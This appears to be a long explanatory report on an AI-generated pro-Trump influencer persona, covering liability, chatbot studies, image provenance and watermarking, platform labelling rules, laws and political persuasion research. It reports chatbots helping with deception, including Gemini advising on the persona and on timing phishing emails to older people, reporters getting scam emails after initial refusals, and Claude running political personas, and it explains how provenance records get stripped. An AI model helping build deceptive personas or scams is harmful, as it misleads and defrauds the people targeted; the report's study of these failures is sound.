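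Google would be hard to hold liable in an American court. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court decided that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the Islamic State use the same services as everyone else. Aiding someone's wrongdoing requires conscious participation in it. Google was more involved than a platform that hosts a stranger's posts, since Gemini wrote advice for Sam's plan, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the company itself knowingly took part.

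The closest case involving AI supports the same conclusion. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving its users the means to deceive shoppers. A user could type in a few words and get a customer review full of invented details. The commission's final order barred Rytr from offering the review tool. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission cancelled the order because it concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law. The commission would have even less reason to pursue Google over Gemini's advice about a niche, which was less directly involved in the deception than the false reviews Rytr's tool wrote. The biography Gemini supplied is more similar to those reviews.

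### How readily chatbots help with deception

*AgentHarm*, a 2025 paper by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, tested chatbots on requests much worse than Sam's. It used 110 openly malicious tasks, with variations, in areas that include fraud and disinformation. When the researchers made no attempt to get around the safeguards, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about 78% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o about half the time and Mistral Large 2, a French model, about 1%. All three are older than the software Sam used. The figures show that Google had trained an earlier Gemini to refuse many plainly harmful requests, but they don't show how that model handled requests that looked harmless.

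Models were less likely to refuse requests for political deception. In a 2025 study, Angus Williams and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London tested 13 models with 2,200 requests for material that a British election disinformation campaign could use. Most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused also rejected innocent questions about elections, and they were more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing point of view. This complicates the argument that Gemini should simply have declined to discuss a MAGA persona, because a crude safeguard might have blocked Emily but allowed her liberal counterpart.

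A Reuters investigation from September 2025, *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam*, tested requests closer to Sam's. Reporters worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, and asked six well-known chatbots to help with fraudulent emails aimed at older people. Some refused at first, but the reporters got usable emails without much trouble. They sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link. Gemini also advised on the best days and hours to reach older people. Like its advice to Sam, this would be unremarkable if the user were planning a garden centre's newsletter. Google strengthened Gemini's safeguards after Reuters told it about the results.

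Automatic filters are bad at detecting deception that consists of friendly messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, examined scams in which someone builds a romance by text over several weeks before asking for money. In a week-long experiment, 46% of participants did what an AI agent asked, compared with 18% for human operators. The safety filters tested on romance scam conversations flagged none of them. Messages such as "how was your day?" are harmless on their own, and most of Sam's requests to Gemini probably were too.

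People outside research labs have also used chatbots to run false personas. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that an influence business had used its model Claude to manage more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook, and to decide when each should like or comment on a post. So a user could get such help from chatbots other than Google's.

None of these tests used Sam's question, in which a user asks for business advice about an invented woman and never mentions deceiving anyone. High refusal rates for openly fraudulent requests are weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond to that question.

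### What the full transcript would show

Sam's messages would be the most useful part of the full transcript. If he wrote that he wanted men to believe Emily was real, Gemini helped with a deception he had described. If he asked only how a digital character could stand out, he bears most of the blame. His messages would also show whether he or Gemini first suggested targeting conservatives, and whether he had already hinted at the answer he wanted. The transcript's date would show whether the advice came before or after Emily's first private messages. Gemini's complete answers would show whether it ever told him to disclose that she was AI-generated.

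Even a complete transcript records just one conversation. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the next day. Gemini can also draw on a user's earlier chats, and Sam used it a lot. It might have suggested fitness or gardening to another student with the same list.

Anyone could test this by asking current models the question many times, in fresh accounts. In one version, the tester would state that followers will know the woman is AI-generated; in another, that the profile will present her as real; and in a third, neither. Each version would offer the same five audiences in a shuffled order. A model choosing at random would pick conservatives about 20% of the time. If a model picked them in 40 out of 50 attempts, the true rate would probably be between 69% and 91%, and the answer Sam received would look like a tendency of the software rather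 than chance.

The researchers should also count how often each model recommends telling followers the truth. If a model gives the same cheerful advice in all three versions, the deception isn't affecting its advice, even when the user describes it explicitly. A model that helps with the first, brings up disclosure in the second and refuses to help hide the truth in the third is doing about as well as a careful human consultant. But the results would describe today's models. To learn how Gemini tended to answer in January, Google would have to run the test on the version Sam used.

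## Why labels and platform rules did not stop it

Emily Hart's posts had no AI label, even though Google marks the pictures its image generator makes and Meta promises to label AI-generated posts when it can identify them. Sam did not add a label, and Meta's rules did not require him to label still pictures, which made up most of the account. Instagram could have added one itself, but its software apparently could not read Google's marks.

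### How a platform can recognise an AI picture

The simplest method is to ask the user. Someone posting an AI-generated picture on Instagram can turn on a setting that labels the post "AI info". This works whichever generator made the picture, but it depends on the user's honesty, and a man who earns money by posing as a woman he invented has an obvious reason to leave the setting off.

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how the file was made, often in a format called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It doesn't depend on the user, because the image generator writes the record, which names the software and identifies the image as AI-generated. The generator adds a fingerprint of the image, which no longer matches if anyone changes the image, and signs the record cryptographically. Anyone with suitable software can then check who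 signed the record and whether it still belongs to that image.

The record is stored alongside the picture, so the two are easily separated. An app that makes a smaller copy for phone screens may save the picture and drop the record, and viewers will see no difference. Social networks often drop the record, according to a Washington Post report cited in Fast Company Middle East's *AI labels were supposed to help users spot fakes*. The article traces the practice to the early web, when it was important to keep files small. A missing record proves little, since most genuine photographs don't have one either.

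An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's version, SynthID, slightly adjusts the colours in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can recognise. The pattern covers the whole image, so it can survive ordinary resizing and compression, although enough of either will weaken it. It carries much less information than a C2PA record, essentially just that Google's AI made or edited the image. A negative result doesn't mean a picture is real, because another company's generator may have made it.

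### What Emily's pictures carried

Pictures from Nano Banana Pro should have carried both a SynthID watermark and C2PA data by the time Sam opened the account in January 2026. Google was already putting SynthID in its AI images. Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* on 20 November that Google was adding C2PA data that week to images Nano Banana Pro made in Gemini.

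Nobody has published a test of any of Sam's original files. He reportedly used a custom AI tool for Emily's face, and if the finished pictures came out of that tool, the C2PA record may have been lost before he uploaded them.

Google also put a small visible sparkle on its images, according to *Nano Banana Pro can detect AI-generated photos* in Tom's Guide. No account of the case mentions one on Emily's pictures. Google began letting users switch the sparkle off on 14 August 2026, as Digital Pakistan reported, but by then the Instagram account had been gone for about six months.

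Emily's followers could have checked her pictures for SynthID themselves. The November announcement said anyone could upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI had made it. A follower who wondered whether Emily was real might have found out in a minute, but only if he knew about the tool and thought to use it.

Instagram was in a better position to check, but it seems to have looked in the wrong part of the file. IPTC, a news industry standards body, has a standard term for marking images as AI-generated, which can go in an ordinary metadata field or inside a C2PA record. Meta's own image generator uses the ordinary field, while Google puts the term inside the C2PA record. IPTC concluded from tests in March 2026 that Instagram seemed to read the ordinary field but not the C2PA record. If so, a picture from Gemini could reach Instagram with its C2PA record intact and still get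 no label. There is also no sign that Instagram could check for Google's SynthID watermark, which Google's own systems detect.

Sam's most successful posts, still pictures set to music, would have been even harder to catch. Adding music meant creating a new video file, and the picture's C2PA record carries over to the video only if the editing software copies it.

### What Meta required of Sam

Meta did not require AI disclosure for most of what Sam posted, contrary to two press accounts. The Daily Beast wrote that lax enforcement had left Emily's posts without the AI labels they should have had, and Fast Company Middle East describes disclosure of synthetic images as the general rule on major social networks.

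In spring 2026, Meta required a label on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered. The requirement "does not apply to images", according to its help page. In the page's examples, a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market and a Reel with a realistic AI voiceover needed labels, but a picture of a person riding a bull did not.

Under this rule, Sam could therefore post a still of Emily in a flag bikini, with any caption, without disclosing that it was AI-generated. The clip of her coming home from a shift at Bellevue did need a label if he posted it on Instagram, because both the woman and her voice were artificial. The rule was less clear about a still picture shown as a Reel with a John Denver song. The file is a video, but nothing in it moves and the song is not AI-generated audio, and Meta's examples don't cover this case.

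The exemption meant Meta had to find AI-generated stills itself. Meta said on its page that it might still label images if its systems detected AI, but warned that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it. The Independent quoted a similar statement Meta had published in February.

Meta already had a disclosure rule for AI-generated people like Emily, but it applied only to advertising. According to Adgully's *Meta asks advertisers to disclose*, anyone who pays to run an ad about politics or a social issue must disclose a photorealistic image of a "realistic-looking person that does not exist". If Sam had paid to promote Emily's caption about deporting immigrants, he would have had to disclose that she was artificial. He posted it without paying instead, and Instagram's ranking system showed it to users.

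A labeling rule can exempt retouched photographs without also exempting images of a woman who doesn't exist. There was a reasonable argument for treating stills leniently, because many ordinary photo editors now use AI for small corrections. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had labeled real photographs "Made with AI" when they had only retouched them, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

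### The February ban

Instagram removed Emily's account for "fraudulent" activity, but there is no evidence that the missing labels led to the removal. Meta hasn't said which rule Sam broke or what drew its attention to the account. The account may have misrepresented who ran it, users may have reported it, or its links to an adult site may have been the problem.

The Facebook page outlasted the Instagram account by at least 52 days and disappeared only after WIRED's report, according to NDTV. Meta probably banned the Instagram account in February over something specific to that account, without checking for a matching Facebook page. If it had decided then that Emily herself was a fraud, it would presumably have removed both.

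In January, 404 Media reported on similar accounts, whose operators posted fake pictures of AI-generated influencers in bed with celebrities such as LeBron James. The accounts did not disclose that the women were artificial, and they sent users to a site selling nude images. 404 Media found two breaches of Instagram's policies and blamed weak enforcement. Emily's account was tamer, so it is not surprising that it lasted several weeks.

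### Fanvue and OnlyFans

The subscription sites take opposite approaches to characters like Emily. OnlyFans lets creators use AI to edit pictures and manage messages but bans "synthetic personas", KQED reported. It verifies creators' identities and requires AI-generated material to show the verified creator. Sam could have passed an identity check as himself, but Emily's face would not have matched his identity document.

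This ban prevents the deception at the point where the customer pays, and many other adult sites have similar bans, according to KQED. But the bans apply only on those sites, so Sam went to Fanvue. They also don't guarantee honesty on OnlyFans, where a real woman's subscribers may be writing to hired staff.

Fanvue relies on disclosure instead. Its guidance has told AI creators to make clear in the profile or with the content that the material is AI-generated. It is unknown whether Emily's page complied, and there is no report that Fanvue warned or penalised Sam. He says he told buyers himself after they had paid, which suggests the page had no prominent notice.

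Fanvue was also well placed to enforce such a rule. It markets itself to AI creators, so it does not have to find a few artificial women among billions of ordinary photographs, as Instagram does. It could ask every new seller whether the person in the pictures exists and show the answer beside the subscription button, where men would see it before their first payment.

### How often platforms label AI posts

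Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has audited the platforms twice. In October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share of images, 55%, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators.

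Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Instagram was the only platform that had not improved since October. The audit took place a month after Emily's ban, so it is good evidence of how Instagram handled AI pictures around that time.

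Even a 14% detection rate would catch most accounts eventually if each post had an independent chance of getting a label. The chance that an account with *n* AI posts never gets one would be:

chance of no label = (1 − 15/105)ⁿ

With 30 posts, roughly a month of Sam's daily work, that comes to about 1%. But Indicator found that the failures depended on the tool that made the picture, the device that uploaded it and the platform. If Instagram couldn't read Google's records, it would have missed all 30 of Emily's pictures for the same reason.

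Labels also appear to be rare on material that does more obvious harm. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found a visible label on only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation in its sample.

### What a label does to the people who see it

In experiments, labels generally reduce belief, but often only modestly. In a 2024 study, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when a label attributed them to AI. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, and it applied to true headlines too.

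A label's wording also matters. Fast Company Middle East describes a 2024 study of AI-manipulated media in which labeling an item "manipulated" or "false" had more effect than only describing how it was made. "AI info" is a very mild label. It could mean that AI had brightened the sky, whereas "this woman does not exist" would be hard to misunderstand.

Instagram users rarely interact with Meta's "AI info" label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, the label appeared on Instagram more than a trillion times, and users clicked on it or took some other action more than 60 million times. That is roughly one action for every 17,000 appearances. The figure doesn't show how many people noticed the label, since some may have read it without doing anything further.

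Patchy labelling can also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. In a study published in 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that people would consider sharing about 30% of false headlines when none carried a warning. When some did, the figure fell to 16% for false headlines with a warning but rose to 36% for those without. Readers apparently took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story. If the same holds for AI labels, a platform that labels one AI picture in seven may make the other six more believable.

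People can also accept a warning and still be swayed. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol showed participants a deepfake video of someone appearing to confess to wrongdoing. Some participants believed the warning that the video was fake, but the video still influenced their judgement of the person's guilt.

None of these experiments involved a bikini picture or a woman who answered messages, so they are only a rough guide to Emily's followers. They make it likely that a clear label would have put off some men but not others. Men deciding whether to pay for her company might have reacted more strongly than people judging headlines, because what they were buying depended more on whether she was real.

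### Meta's rules after the ban

Meta has since closed most of the gaps in its rules that allowed Emily's account to operate. Instagram first introduced an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts, described in MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*. Sam would have had little reason to use it.

On 31 August 2026, Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and added a penalty for not using it. According to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026), Instagram can stop recommending an unlabelled account that presents an AI-generated person as its owner. A human creator who merely uses AI tools doesn't need the label. This rule fits Emily better than any rule about single posts because it covers the claim that she is a real person.

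Meta then dropped the exemption for still images. Since 2 December 2026, it has required labels on realistic AI-generated images, as it does for video and audio, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). The rule covers content that viewers could reasonably mistake for something real, but not minor edits. When Meta detects an unlabelled post, it can stop recommending it to people who don't follow the account, and after repeated offences it can stop recommending the whole account. Facebook is also introducing an "AI-generated Page" label, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*.

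Losing recommendations would have hurt Sam badly, because he relied on Instagram to show Emily's Reels to strangers. Without recommendations, her account might never have grown far beyond its first 1,000 followers.

Meta says, on the other hand, that adding an AI label does not reduce a post's reach. So Sam could now label Emily as AI-generated, keep the rage bait and still reach strangers, though some might be less inclined to subscribe.

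These measures still depend on detection, and Meta acknowledges that it can't label everything. It also expects to flag some content wrongly. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, warned that wider enforcement could produce more false positives. Creators who think Meta has wrongly flagged them can ask for a review. A real nurse who lost her audience because software misclassified her as AI-generated would have a serious complaint.

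Meta also has mixed incentives. Fast Company Middle East points out that AI-generated material is cheap to make and keeps people scrolling, and that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has called it "a whole new category of content". The new rules reflect these incentives, since they penalise hiding the use of AI but leave AI-generated influencers free to grow.

### The laws and their dates

Four sets of rules could apply to an account like Emily's, but only India's took effect early enough to matter.

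| Law | In force from | Who must do what | Emily Hart |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's rules on synthetic content | 20 February 2026 | Large platforms must ask users to declare realistic AI content, check the answer and label it | Covered, for the last days of the Instagram account at most and for about two months of the Facebook page |
| New York's law on synthetic performers | 9 June 2026 | Advertisers must disclose AI-generated performers | Would cover advertisements for her T-shirts; too late |
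| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | AI companies must mark output; people using AI professionally must disclose deepfakes | Probably covers posts reaching the EU; too late |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 for large AI companies, 1 January 2027 for large platforms | AI companies must embed hidden marks; platforms must show provenance data | Places duties on Google and Meta, not Sam; too late |

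India's rules fit the case most closely. They cover realistic content showing a person viewers would probably take to be real, so it does not matter that Emily was invented. Sam was also in India when he posted her pictures. The rules took effect on 20 February, so they overlapped with the Instagram account for nine days at most, and not at all if Instagram had already banned it. The Facebook page stayed up for about another 60 days. Nobody has reported whether Facebook asked Sam for a declaration or whether he posted anything new there during that time. If he posted nothing new, the page is a poor test of the rules.

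New York's law covers advertisements, so it would apply more easily to Emily's sales pitches than to her political captions. It would require a disclosure on a picture of her modelling the "Pretty Tired of Stupid Democrats" shirt, but probably not on one of her ice fishing, captioned with a complaint about immigrants. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later violation. Sam may have earned only a few thousand dollars in total, so even one or two fines would have taken much of it, if New York could have collected them from a student abroad.

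The European rules apply to AI content that reaches the EU, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Sam heard from a man in Germany, so some of his posts did. But Emily may not count as a deepfake, which the Act defines as realistic AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Emily was not an existing person, but a picture of her outside a real hospital might qualify because it shows an existing place. A court could also doubt that the Act should govern an account aimed at Americans just because a few Europeans found it.

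California's law would have been the most useful against the technical failure. Its first part would have changed little for Emily, because Google already embedded hidden marks in its pictures. Its second part will require large platforms to detect provenance data in widely used formats, show it to users and avoid knowingly stripping it out where that is technically feasible. This addresses problems like Instagram's apparent failure to read C2PA, but it would not have helped with a picture that had lost its provenance data before Sam uploaded it.

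Laws that place duties on Google and Meta are also much easier to enforce than laws aimed at users like Sam, because regulators know where the companies are and can impose fines large enough to deter them.

### Labels, identity checks and locations

Compulsory labels would help followers who care whether an influencer like Emily is real, because they can't act on that preference until someone tells them she is AI-generated. The usual objection is that men like Emily's followers don't care. Sam says a few told him so, and Dickson believes it of most of them. But men who don't care lose nothing by seeing a label, so the objection shows at most that labels would do little for them.

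Besides the questions Emily's buyers kept asking, there is some evidence that people do mind. TechRepublic reports that Instagram changed its profile label after hearing from users who were frustrated to learn that seemingly real people were AI-generated.

An identity check might not have stopped Sam. His passport would have confirmed that a real adult ran the account, and the platform could have given him a verified badge while he went on posting as Emily. The check at OnlyFans works because the site compares the document with the person in the pictures. Applying that to all of Instagram would be drastic, since some people use false names there to escape a violent partner or criticise a government.

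Showing where an account is based, as X does, would have addressed Emily's supposed politics, a part of the deception that an AI label does not cover. Fans who saw "India" on the profile of a nurse from Buffalo might have doubted her politics too.

However, people can easily explain away a location. One man saw New Delhi on Emily's Facebook profile and assumed she was visiting. Showing a location also does not help identify fake accounts run from inside the United States, and it can cast suspicion on honest people who live abroad or are travelling.

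The most useful measure for this account would have been a plain notice, on the profile and beside Fanvue's subscription button, that Emily was AI-generated. Sam would still have found customers, but they would have known what they were buying before they paid. Instagram's rules did not ensure that at the time, and neither, as far as anyone has reported, did Fanvue's.

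## Whether such accounts matter for politics

Emily Hart was one of hundreds of AI-generated pro-Trump personas on social media in early 2026, and the best known had more than 60 times as many followers as she did. Her Instagram account had about 15,000 followers at its peak and disappeared eight months before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, so it can hardly have affected them. It is harder to say whether all these accounts together affected the elections, because researchers have counted many of them but know little about their effect on opinions.

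### Jessica Foster

The first Instagram video of Jessica Foster, the invented soldier who probably gave Sam the idea, appeared on Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025. It showed her sitting beneath an American flag in a tight shirt, with a caption asking straight men who liked army girls to comment. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that more than 50 pictures and videos followed in under four months, showing her with Melania Trump, Vladimir Putin, Volodymyr Zelensky and the footballer Lionel Messi. The account's owner kept the posts topical. When a reporter asked the owner for comment in March, the only response was a new picture of Foster on a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz.

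By then she had a million followers and more than 100,000 comments, despite obvious mistakes in the pictures. Her insignia suggested a staff sergeant in one place and a one-star general in another. She gave a speech at the "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. Some commenters pointed out that she was AI-generated, while many others sent hearts, so her follower count doesn't show how many people believed she was real.

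Foster often showed her feet, and her profile led to an OnlyFans page selling pictures of feet. The Daily Beast, citing Fast Company, reported that subscribing was free but that tips came to hundreds of dollars per post.

OnlyFans bans wholly artificial characters. On 13 March, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Briefing*, a newsletter from Indicator, that OnlyFans had said Foster's account belonged to a creator whose identity it had checked. Silverman subscribed and found pictures that seemed to show a real woman with her face hidden. A week later, OnlyFans told The Washington Post that it had removed the account for breaking its rules. Both statements could be true if a real woman was selling pictures of her own body under Foster's face.

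Foster moved to Fanvue, where her page promised to answer every message but asked for patience because she was "not a robot". Meta confirmed that Instagram later removed her account for violating its policies, according to Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*. Nobody has publicly identified the owner. In about two weeks, Silverman found ten accounts, including Foster's, that used fake celebrity photos to send men to paid sites. Together they had nearly 3 million followers.

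### Stolen faces in 2024

Two years earlier, in 2024, people who created fake accounts of attractive Trump supporters usually used stolen photographs of real women. That year, CNN and the Centre for Information Resilience, a non-profit group, investigated 56 profiles on X, including fake Trump supporters with photographs taken from 17 European fashion and beauty influencers. One of the women, Debbie Nederlof, asked why she, "from a small place in Germany", should care about American politics, according to KION, a Californian station that carried CNN's report.

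A persona called Luna used Nederlof's pictures and gained more than 30,000 followers, about twice as many as Emily. Ynetnews reported that the fake accounts also spread false claims about vaccines. The investigators found no evidence directly implicating the Trump campaign, and the motive remained unclear.

### Hundreds of avatars before the midterms

The New York Times began tracking AI-generated pro-Trump posts on TikTok in January 2026, the month Sam opened Emily's account. By late April it had found at least 304 accounts sharing them. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen across three platforms, and the security company Alethea found nine on YouTube, according to *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), a reprint of the investigation in the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

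Many of these accounts were crude copies of each other. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all said, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." Their captions were all missing the same space after a comma. The founder of an AI advertising company estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 to make.

Most of the known audiences were modest. Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views, though bots may have inflated these numbers. One avatar spoke with a heavy foreign accent in its first two videos and switched to an American one the next day. It reached a much larger audience when Trump reposted its unfounded claims about California's governor.

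The Republican National Committee denied any involvement in the accounts. By then, campaigns were openly using AI. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported more than 200 AI-made campaign commercials by October. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, found it unclear whether even these ads would bring out voters.

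### The fear that a business becomes a weapon

Joan Donovan, who researches media manipulation at Boston University, thinks the biggest risk is that a way of making money can be turned into information warfare. Anonymous operators could use their accounts as a "bot army" to spread propaganda or wartime talking points. An account like Foster's would be useful for this because it already has a large audience that enjoys looking at it, which is the hard part to build. The owner could sell the account, and its followers would still see the same woman.

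Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found one possible example, although it didn't start with an AI-generated woman. An X account with more than 200,000 followers presented itself as a Philippine culture blog but had begun posting pro-China material and divisive content about the United States. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its first owner had sold it.

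Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that teaches people about AI, told The New York Times that flooding TikTok with such videos seemed designed to "give a false sense of a majority opinion". This could affect even people who don't follow any of these accounts, since people judge what is normal partly by what others appear to think.

### The case that it is only a business

Daniel Schiff, who co-directs the Purdue laboratory, said many of the operators were "using politics as a means rather than an end". One pro-Trump avatar's profile led to a shop selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500, according to The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026), a reprint of an AFP report. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and found "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that the accounts were run by spammers, and it began removing them. That finding deserves some weight because TikTok can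 see login records that outsiders can't, but spam is also less embarrassing for a platform than foreign interference.

PolitiFact found that many AI-generated military personas didn't appear to seek money. Some of their owners could have been building an audience to sell to later.

The other half of this argument is that followers already agree with what they read. The first men who wrote to Emily already supported Trump, so there were few among them to convert.

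Donovan and Schiff could both be right about the operators. A caption about deporting immigrants will have the same effect on a reader whether a sincere propagandist or a bored student posts it. The important disagreement is over what that effect is. The caption might change the reader's mind or his vote. It might harden views he already holds, which could still matter if it makes an unenthusiastic Republican angry enough to turn out in a midterm election. Or he might look at the bikini photo and leave a tip without changing how he votes.

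### What AI-written persuasion can do

AI-written arguments can move opinions, usually by a few points on a 100-point scale. In 2025, Hui Bai and colleagues reported three experiments in which 4,829 Americans read short messages about policies such as a ban on smoking in public. The AI-written messages moved support by a few points, about as much as messages by ordinary people.

In another 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. For the conversations the researchers followed up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

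Changing a vote for president is harder. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Trump or his opponent, Kamala Harris. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

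Participants in these studies agreed to take part and paid attention to an argument, mostly for a few minutes, whereas Emily Hart's followers saw slogans between other people's videos for weeks. Hackenburg's team also found that the models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. "Christ is king, abortion is murder" contains no facts to check and no argument to dispute. A single caption of Emily's was therefore probably much less persuasive than the messages in these experiments.

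Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025, from two experiments with 10,417 people, that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Much of the difficulty is getting people to pay attention at all. Emily had an advantage over a chatbot here because men chose to look at her. Sam had largely solved the problem of getting attention, though he used it to sell pictures.

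### Months of following someone

The closest experimental test of following a persona like Hart used real people. From August to December 2024, Eunji Kim, John Marshall and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and offered some of them payment for passing quizzes on what they had watched. Participants offered payment took more liberal positions by the election. Creators who mostly posted about nonpolitical topics had a larger effect per political video, apparently because viewers trusted them more.

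This is good evidence that following someone likeable for months can change opinions, and it suggests that Emily's posts about beer and ice fishing could have made her politics more persuasive. But the creators in the study were real people, and the participants were younger than the men who wrote to Emily. The participants were also paid to watch creators they might not have chosen, while Emily's followers chose her, and most of those who wrote to her seem to have shared her views from the start.

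Two studies of X suggest that a feed can also harden opinions. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days to show them either more hostile political content or less of it. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points out of 100. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 users to a chronological feed or to X's ranking system for seven weeks. Those who switched to the ranking system moved to the right on some issues. They also began following conservative activists, and kept following them after the experiment.

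A 2020 experiment on Facebook had a different result. Researchers working with Meta removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months, and the resulting paper's title, as listed by Tech Policy Press, says that reshares "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions". So exposure does not always have a measurable effect on opinions.

Emily's rage bait resembles the hostile posts in Piccardi's experiment, and Sam meant it to reach liberals as well. A liberal who took her for a typical conservative may have come to think worse of conservatives in general. Nobody has tested this for AI-generated personas, but it seems at least as likely as a caption persuading a liberal to vote for Trump.

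### Who saw fake accounts in 2020

The best figures on exposure come from *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used Meta's records of 49 networks that hid who was behind them. At least 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15% of active users, saw the networks' posts, as did 3 million on Instagram.

Meta classed 36 of the networks as profit-seeking and 13 as political. The profit-seeking networks reached 27.7 million people on Facebook, compared with 15.3 million for the political ones. Sixteen of the profit-seeking networks came from the Balkans, where teenagers in Veles had made money from Trump stories in 2016, and 11 came from India, where Sam lives, and neighbouring Pakistan and Bangladesh.

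These numbers include anyone who saw a post for as little as a quarter of a second. In the weeks before the election, posts from the networks made up an average of 0.3% of the political content seen by participants who encountered any of them. Even at the 99th percentile, the share was only 3%.

Most of the spread came from ordinary users. The largest network, which an American marketing firm ran for the conservative group Turning Point USA, reached 1.3 million Facebook users directly and 13 million through reshares by people outside it. Removing the fake accounts therefore addresses only part of the spread.

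Appel and colleagues also compared survey answers from people who had and had not seen posts from two of the profit-seeking networks. Those who had were worse at telling true information from false. The difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for earlier traits such as age, ideology and trust in the media, which suggests that the networks mostly reached people who were already worse at this. The researchers warn that the comparison doesn't show whether the posts had an effect, because unmeasured differences between the groups could have distorted it.

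The 2020 data are also a poor guide to AI-generated women on Instagram. Profit-seeking networks reached only about 35,000 American adults on Instagram during the study. Jessica Foster alone later had nearly 30 times that many followers, though some were abroad.

### What X's location feature showed

In November 2025, X began showing where each account was based, and users soon found that many popular MAGA accounts were outside the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found supposedly American political accounts in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. Some had been leading spreaders of false claims, including the claim that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a 2024 presidential debate.

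Some of these accounts were much like Emily's. The investigator Benjamin Strick pointed out several, supposedly run by Trump-supporting women, that X listed as based in Thailand, according to Axios (2025). A large fan page for Ivanka Trump appeared to be connected to the Nigerian version of Apple's or Google's app store.

The locations weren't always right. X placed Hank Green, an American YouTuber, in Japan. Social Media Today reported that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said X had used an older and inaccurate method of estimating location. Some old accounts also showed the wrong country of creation because their owners had used a VPN (a service that routes a connection through another place) or a device that did something similar. X warned that travel could also affect the result.

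A VPN can also hide a foreign operator's location, so the feature could miss deception. One surprising location is weak evidence about a particular account, but finding dozens of "American patriots" on other continents is much stronger evidence of a general practice, because random errors would be unlikely to produce so many.

Even a correct location doesn't show why someone runs an account. Fortune found no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign governments. X shares revenue with some popular accounts, so a person in Thailand or Nigeria could be writing about Trump to make money, as Sam was.

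### Governments and profit-seekers

Governments do run such campaigns. Before the 2026 midterms, fake videos on X showed actors and musicians, including Robert De Niro and Cher, attacking Democrats. Two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees said Russia was responsible for a campaign against candidates, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026). The operators also used bots to inflate view counts, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), so a high view count on a fake video may not reflect real viewers.

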